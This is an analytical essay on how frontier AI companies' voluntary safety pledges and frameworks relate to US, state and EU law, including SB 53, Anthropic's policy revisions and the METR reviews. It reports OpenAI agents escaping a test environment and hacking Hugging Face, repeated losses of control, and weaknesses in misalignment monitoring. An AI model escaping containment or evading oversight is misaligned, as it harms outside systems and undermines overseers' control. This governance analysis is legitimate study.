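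The results also go to each company's own board. INPO, by contrast, shows its grades to the chief executives of all its member utilities. The accord's four layers do not let rivals or the public see the audits, so they do not meet Wang and colleagues' third recommendation. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

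The accord is also narrower, concentrating on dangerous abilities and models that hack, which were the urgent problems in September 2026. Its four layers do not mention labeling AI-generated content or research on risks to society, and they do not single out protecting model weights, where the companies had shown the least in 2024.

A company that breaks either set of promises could still face consequences under ordinary law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive business practices, which might include a false public promise, but Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would handle AI misuse. Private lawsuits look like a more immediate threat. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face hack in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a computer fraud law. Plaintiffs in later cases could cite the accord's promise to keep models from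 hacking as evidence of what a careful company does.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Companies can also get into legal trouble by cooperating too closely. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

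The suit could affect what companies promise even if it fails. An agreement to delay powerful models would restrict what customers can buy, and would be much harder to defend in court than an agreement that each company will hire an auditor, which leaves them free to compete on price, quality and speed. Lawyers are therefore likely to steer joint pledges toward procedures and away from limits on development, even if a limit would reduce the risk more.

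The accord's regular meetings on safety standards could raise the same problem if the companies discuss release dates. Trump's signature may reassure them, but generally only Congress can grant exemptions from antitrust law. Maxwell and colleagues' case for letting chemical companies agree on pollution cuts applies here too, since a frontier AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others.

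### Do the pledges keep a law away or prepare one?

House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks outside the White House on the day of the signing gave some support to the view that pledges forestall laws. He would not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's principles and its layers of review. The vice president also spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as "mission accomplished," in the words of *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Officials in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments reacted to voluntary programs in much the same way.

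But the deadlock predated the accord, since Congress had no consensus and Trump opposed regulation before anyone signed. In objecting to Warner's bill, Cruz said that it gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much power and that federal standards also had to address the patchwork of state laws. Lawmakers kept working after the accord, and by early December there were three serious federal proposals. The government had still acted after the earlier round of commitments, when Biden issued an executive order with mandatory requirements in October 2023, three months after the first companies signed. Trump later rescinded the order.

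A promise is also a weaker way to forestall a law than the pollution cuts in Maxwell and colleagues' model, because companies could not reverse those cuts, while an AI company can dismiss its auditor next year. Senator Brian Schatz made a related point in the Senate when he asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

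The first evidence that the pledges prepare the way for a law is that both texts anticipate regulation. Some signatories have gone further. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each described the accord as a start.

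Senator Thom Tillis suggested how a pledge might become a rule. According to Roll Call, he wanted the industry to work out which "self-imposed" rules it could operate under, perhaps followed by a certification similar to international quality management standards. If all six companies hire auditors and agree on standards in January, they will have created the kind of widely accepted practice that the July FRONTIER Act would have required.

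A pledge could therefore delay a law and shape the one that passes. This would suit a company that can accept audits but wants to avoid stricter duties. A law modeled on the accord would require outside auditors and board committees, which the signatories should already have. Warner's bill would also have given the government access to models before release and set deadlines for reporting incidents, neither of which is in the accord's four layers.

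## Frontier safety frameworks written before any law required them

In September 2023, two months after the first White House commitments, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a more detailed commitment that no law required. The policy described which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company would test for them, and which protections it would put in place before going further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such policies earlier that year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

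OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks. Only those three already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined the agreement later.

By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for on-device AI.

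Explaining a later revision of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". A company's memory of its own motives is weak evidence, but an earlier version of the policy is consistent with that account. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of the think tank GovAI, note that Anthropic promised it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

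Anthropic also wanted the policy to work inside the company by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. Responsible AI staff at other companies had cited expected laws for a similar purpose.

### From a threshold to a decision

A framework is mostly a set of rules that require a company to have certain protections if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic's rule on weapons is one example.

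Version 2.2 of the policy set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic uses substitutes. For its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

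A model that crossed the threshold needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include limits on access, defenses against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

Anthropic then had to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The tests were inconclusive, so the company chose caution when a model came close, and it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. The policy implied that Anthropic would have held the model back if the protections had not been ready. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies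 take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

OpenAI's framework follows similar steps but has two levels. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous area needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development.

These rules seem to have changed what some companies did. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, and reports that some other companies adopted similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. On this threat, companies' conduct converged somewhat, as did their documents. It probably helped that the safeguards were not too expensive, since Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

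### Nine shared elements and a median score of 18 percent

METR compared the twelve frameworks and found nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
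| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six companies (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) included all nine, and the average framework included 82 percent. By this measure, the frameworks had become much more similar in just over two years.

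Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, examined how much these frameworks commit a company to in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

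| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The two studies are compatible because METR recorded whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues compared its content with established practice. For example, METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, but it counted stated intentions. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail.

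Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores "may be natural given the nascency of AI risk management", since other industries have had decades of practice. That is a reasonable defense of the technical scores, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, and even the best practices combined earn only 39 percent for analyzing risk. The defense is weak for governance, since other industries long ago worked out how to appoint a risk officer or order an internal audit. A company could reach 75 percent on governance by copying what its peers have already written down.

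The scores have other limits. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the work that proposed the benchmark, and companies might reasonably dispute some of its criteria. The scores also measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

### Similar headings, different promises

Almost every framework covers biological weapons, but the companies measure the danger differently. In METR's excerpts, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools, Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI, and Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

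Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. Suppose a new model helps a biology student exactly as much as a rival's model that is already on sale. All of that help counts under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests, but Meta could argue that none of it counts under its own, because the student could use the rival's model instead.

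The promises also differ in how firmly they bind the company. Most frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions, including a pause in development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An outsider reading such a framework cannot predict what the company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its promises.

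Some frameworks focus on dangers other than catastrophes. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. This focus may partly explain why it scored so low against criteria borrowed from nuclear power.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear explanation. The best-known weakening, which Anthropic did explain, came on 24 February 2026, when the company published version 3.0 of its policy and stopped promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

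The original policy included a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The table below draws on Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new versions.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
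| Risk the company cannot keep acceptable | Implied promise to pause, with an escape clause if rivals had weaker protections | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state-level hackers | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
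| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an assessment of overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic explained the change partly by trouble with its thresholds. It had hoped that a model crossing one would alert governments and rivals, but it was too unsure of its tests to make a strong case for others to act. It also thought that American politics had turned against regulation, and it did not believe it could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had said that meeting its top standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

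The worry behind all this was that less careful companies could take the lead if Anthropic paused and others did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

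Many critics felt misled. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. According to the post itself, Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

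Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the promise, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They still thought a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not get the same reaction if the company released the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise and skip the new reports. On balance, though, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

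That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't address the complaint about trust. The escape clause was in a footnote, and according to the critic, employees described the policy as binding. People who relied on what employees said had no good reason to look for the footnote.

Costs help explain which safeguards Anthropic kept and which it dropped. It kept classifiers, which are affordable. A pause would cost revenue every day it lasted and send customers to rivals, much as removing trackers did for websites before the GDPR applied. Anthropic now makes its most expensive safeguards depend on what the rest of the industry does.

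Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for a law that binds everyone. By October 2026 the company had a draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it was better than no bill, given how much state law it would override.

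In 2026, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, to improve safety. Cotra (2026) mentions this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, while arguing for shared standards. Anthropic had not promised to slow down, so a company may act on a danger it can see even when its policy does not require it to. But outsiders could not have known in advance what would make Anthropic slow down or for how long, which its old policy was supposed to specify.

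The policy has kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions between April and July 2026. The changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision makes sense when models improve this fast, but anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy must first establish which version applied.

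### What METR found in the risk reports

The risk reports introduced in version 3.0 let outsiders compare the policy with what the company does. Anthropic had already published a trial version in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with a review by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for obligations that the company's own policy might later impose.

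According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page August 2026 report covers three threats: misaligned models (those that act on aims their developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the first of these for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or training. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

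METR's reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest sign in METR's findings of a gap between what Anthropic published and what it did in practice.

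The October review was fairly light, though. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they compared the company's private account of its conduct with its public one, whereas an INPO inspector visits the nuclear plant in person. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

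METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covered AI's role in speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. However, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. As Anthropic had described with biology, informed people can be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when they set the threshold themselves.

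METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is serious, because publishing the details could speed up the race that makes a pause such a disadvantage. METR was free to disclose the redactions, but without the evidence, readers can do little except rely on its judgment.

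Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and rival companies can learn which methods work.

Outside review can at least change the documents. METR (2026) reviewed an argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes it expected Anthropic to include in the public version.

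### Why the frameworks look alike

The frameworks could be similar because the companies expected similar laws, copied each other, or had experts who came to the same view of the dangers. All three explanations can be partly true, but they predict somewhat different patterns.

If expected law were the main cause, the companies most exposed to a coming law should have been the most eager to write a framework. Yet METR lists Mistral, a French company subject to the EU's AI Act, among the signatories that had not published one, while G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea had. One company is weak evidence, and Mistral may have prepared documents for regulators without publishing them.

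Anticipation of regulation is a better explanation for the later frameworks than for the first few. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, when the EU and California both settled rules that refer to such documents. But by then companies were also acting on the promises they made at Seoul, so it is unclear from the timing how much each influenced them.

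More direct evidence of copying comes from Williams and Freund, who report that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. METR also introduced the concept, has written example frameworks and offers to advise developers, so companies could have ended up with the same structure without reading each other's drafts. Personnel managers and employment lawyers similarly helped spread grievance procedures among American employers. Copying would also explain why companies agree on the headings but differ on what goes under them, since headings are easy to borrow.

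Companies that copy each other's frameworks can spread weaker promises as easily as strong ones. In December 2025, METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's. If several of the other seven companies now drop theirs, that will be further evidence that they were following Anthropic, though they could also be responding to the same competition.

Shared technical judgment probably explains why the frameworks list similar dangers. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, nine cover cyberattacks as a separate category, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Companies have tested for some of these abilities and found them growing. But the frameworks set different thresholds, which suggests that the companies' experts have not agreed on how to measure the danger. Cotra describes the science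 of loss-of-control risk as immature, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

Chinese regulators had not required companies to write frontier safety frameworks when the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released one in July 2025 as a model for other developers. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes governments around the world as independently reaching similar conclusions about catastrophic risks.

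The Shanghai framework, however, appears to borrow from the American ones. It has the same if-then structure, and for biological risks it recommends LAB-Bench, the same set of questions that Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The framework may well reflect the same view of the dangers that the American companies hold, and five months earlier Chinese authorities had put AI security incidents on a national list of emergencies to monitor and prevent. But copying explains the similar structure and tests more easily than the expectation of a particular law does.

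## What happened when safety frameworks became law

California was the first American state to make voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The European Union had already published a related code of practice in summer 2025 for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

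### What each law requires

A framework under SB 53 covers much the same topics as the ones companies had written for themselves. It must explain, among other things, how the company secures the weights of unreleased models and governs its own use of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The company must also publish a report on each new model, covering its risk assessment and any outside evaluations, and give employees a protected way to raise concerns. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must also regularly send that office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

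New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. A 2026 rewrite aligned the act with California's law, which has no such ban. Illinois lawmakers sent their own bill to the governor in June 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the New York and California laws.

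The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and developers can sign the EU's code to show that they comply. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. The EU sets more of the framework's content than California, which leaves most of it to the company. A regulator reads the frameworks submitted in the EU, while California makes them public.

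| | California | New York, as rewritten | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same companies | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Framework goes to | The public | The public | The AI Office |
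| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three requires a company to stop at a fixed level of danger. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had conditions for halting a release, but neither California nor New York requires a framework to include them. A company that includes such conditions in its SB 53 framework must follow them, but it can remove them.

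Other states are considering the same model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an order that could cost states federal funding. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to narrow or roll back their laws, but did not stop those in California, New York and Illinois. Support from some of the companies they regulate probably helped those three states' laws survive.

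### How well had the companies guessed?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already followed. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the claim is mostly right about what companies had put in writing. Most of the twelve published frameworks already covered dangerous abilities, safeguards and the security of model weights.

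The companies guessed well partly because lawmakers used their practice as the model. In employment law, the process Edelman calls legal endogeneity took decades, as judges gradually came to accept what employers did. With AI safety frameworks, legislators wrote the practice into a statute about two years after the first company adopted it. Companies also spent money to influence the laws. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's blog, discusses a Politico report that Anthropic and OpenAI were using lobbyists and rival political funds to shape state AI laws, and notes that neither was trying to stop the laws.

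Reporting to the government was newer. At the end of 2024, only two of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. SB 53 requires large developers to share such information regularly and to report serious incidents by a deadline. It also lets employees sue the company if their whistleblower rights are violated, a right that no voluntary framework could create.

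Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Neither company seems to have objected to having a safety framework, since both had published one. Mistral signed the whole code, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework, but METR had found no published one by December 2025. This supports the suspicion that some companies prepare documents for regulators that the public does not see.

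### The hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The public found out because OpenAI disclosed it.

SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. The hack did far less harm, and the models were still in testing. The companies' own frameworks gave lawmakers little to copy on loss of control. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues had found that safeguards against it were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research directions rather than safeguards.

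OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development, but only for models with "Critical" abilities. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rule that depends on a company's own estimate of its model fails when the estimate is wrong. Making the rule legally binding does not help, because a company that underestimates its model in good faith can still comply fully with its framework.

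OpenAI then made changes that SB 53 had not required. It paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also began checking every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, for signs of trouble, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The checks add roughly 20 percent to the computing a model needs, and OpenAI made them mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. OpenAI took on this large, continuing expense because of an accident, after seven months of SB 53 had not led it to do so.

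### Why a precise promise is riskier

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it largely decides what to commit to in that framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every dangerous model for three weeks before release, while another promises outside testing "as appropriate". If the first company tests for two weeks, it has broken its framework. The second can test for two days and argue that this was appropriate. The more careful company faces the greater legal risk, so its lawyers have good reason to suggest vaguer wording.

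A dispute arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

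OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

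The framework's ambiguity gave OpenAI a defense, but it also helped to cause the accusation. If the framework had plainly said that both conditions had to be met, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. Vague language therefore does not always protect a company under the law. A clear but undemanding promise is safest, because a precise promise is risky only if the company might later want to break it.

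SB 53's fines are probably too small to explain much of what companies write in their safety frameworks. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the law's main duties cover. The EU's maximum is at least 15 times as large for that company and about 600 times as large for one with $20 billion in revenue. Fines for several violations could add up in California, but a large developer is likely to worry more about publicity and other lawsuits.

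### Have companies weakened their frameworks because of the law?

Anthropic now puts its legal promises and its voluntary ones in separate documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In a footnote, the February 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and leaves SB 53's definition to other documents. It also describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

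One would expect this from a company whose lawyers had thought about which sentences could lead to a fine. A more benign reading is that a company would have reason to write less about safety if everything it wrote were enforceable, and a separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic set goals it may miss. Anthropic says in the policy that it will publicly grade itself against the roadmap. The drawback is that its more ambitious promises are in the document that is harder to enforce.

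Anthropic cited competition as its reason for weakening the policy, and competition explains the change at least as well as legal caution does. Stelling and colleagues had also found that companies were already wording their frameworks loosely and weakening them in revisions before the law took effect. The case that SB 53 made frameworks vaguer therefore rests mostly on the incentive and on one company's footnotes. A careful comparison of all the frameworks before and after January 2026 would be better evidence.

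SB 53 does little to stop a company from lowering its promises openly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the law as requiring a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. Anthropic had praised the law for preventing companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and published a long explanation, so outsiders knew what had changed.

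### Enforcement so far

The largest case began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He sued under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and do not depend on its definition of a safety incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while failing to follow its internal policies. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

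No court has yet tested these allegations, but they show that a company's safety promises can be used against it even where no AI statute applies. Moving a promise from a compliance document to a voluntary policy may therefore protect a company less than its lawyers hope.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble learning how often the company's models escaped.

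Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit a few days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order changing the companies' conduct. Much of its introduction quotes the companies' own warnings, such as a statement in Anthropic's stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The groups use these statements as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. A company that speaks frankly about risk could therefore end up worse off in court than one that says nothing, which is a bad result for laws meant to make companies disclose more.

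The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU's rules have much the same gap as California's.

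### What the companies ask for now

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to make the law stricter. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen security throughout a model's development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

Because of the hack, OpenAI knew where the law fell short, and the change it requested would fill a real gap. It was also already paying for extra monitoring, so a legal duty would make rivals that had not yet started bear a similar cost. DuPont was in a comparable position when governments phased out CFCs, and the stricter rule was probably still worth having.

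*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023, so it may no longer fully reflect the company's views.

| Company | Who would decide on a release? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with random assignment to keep them independent |
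| OpenAI | Not addressed, though an existing federal center would become the main testing body | Independent audits in every state law |
| Google | The developer, which would certify its model to a new federal body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Yearly audits by established audit firms |
| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models | Testing as part of the license |
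| Meta | The developer, which would share partly trained models and technical staff with the government | No mention of outside audits |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept outside audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want whistleblower protection across the industry. All five would give the federal government a role in testing or overseeing frontier models. The companies already do most of these things or have promised to. The six signatories of the White House accord, for instance, have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December.

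The companies disagree about who should be able to stop a release. Anthropic would give an agency that power, and Microsoft's licensing plan implies the same. Google prefers that developers issue their own certificates. Meta rejects any review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. It is not surprising that the companies' agreement ends here, because a blocked release is also the most expensive outcome for a developer.

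The companies also disagree about state laws. Anthropic would accept a federal law overriding them only if that law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI treats state laws as steps toward a national standard and would reserve national security and highly technical reviews for the federal government. Google has taken no explicit position.

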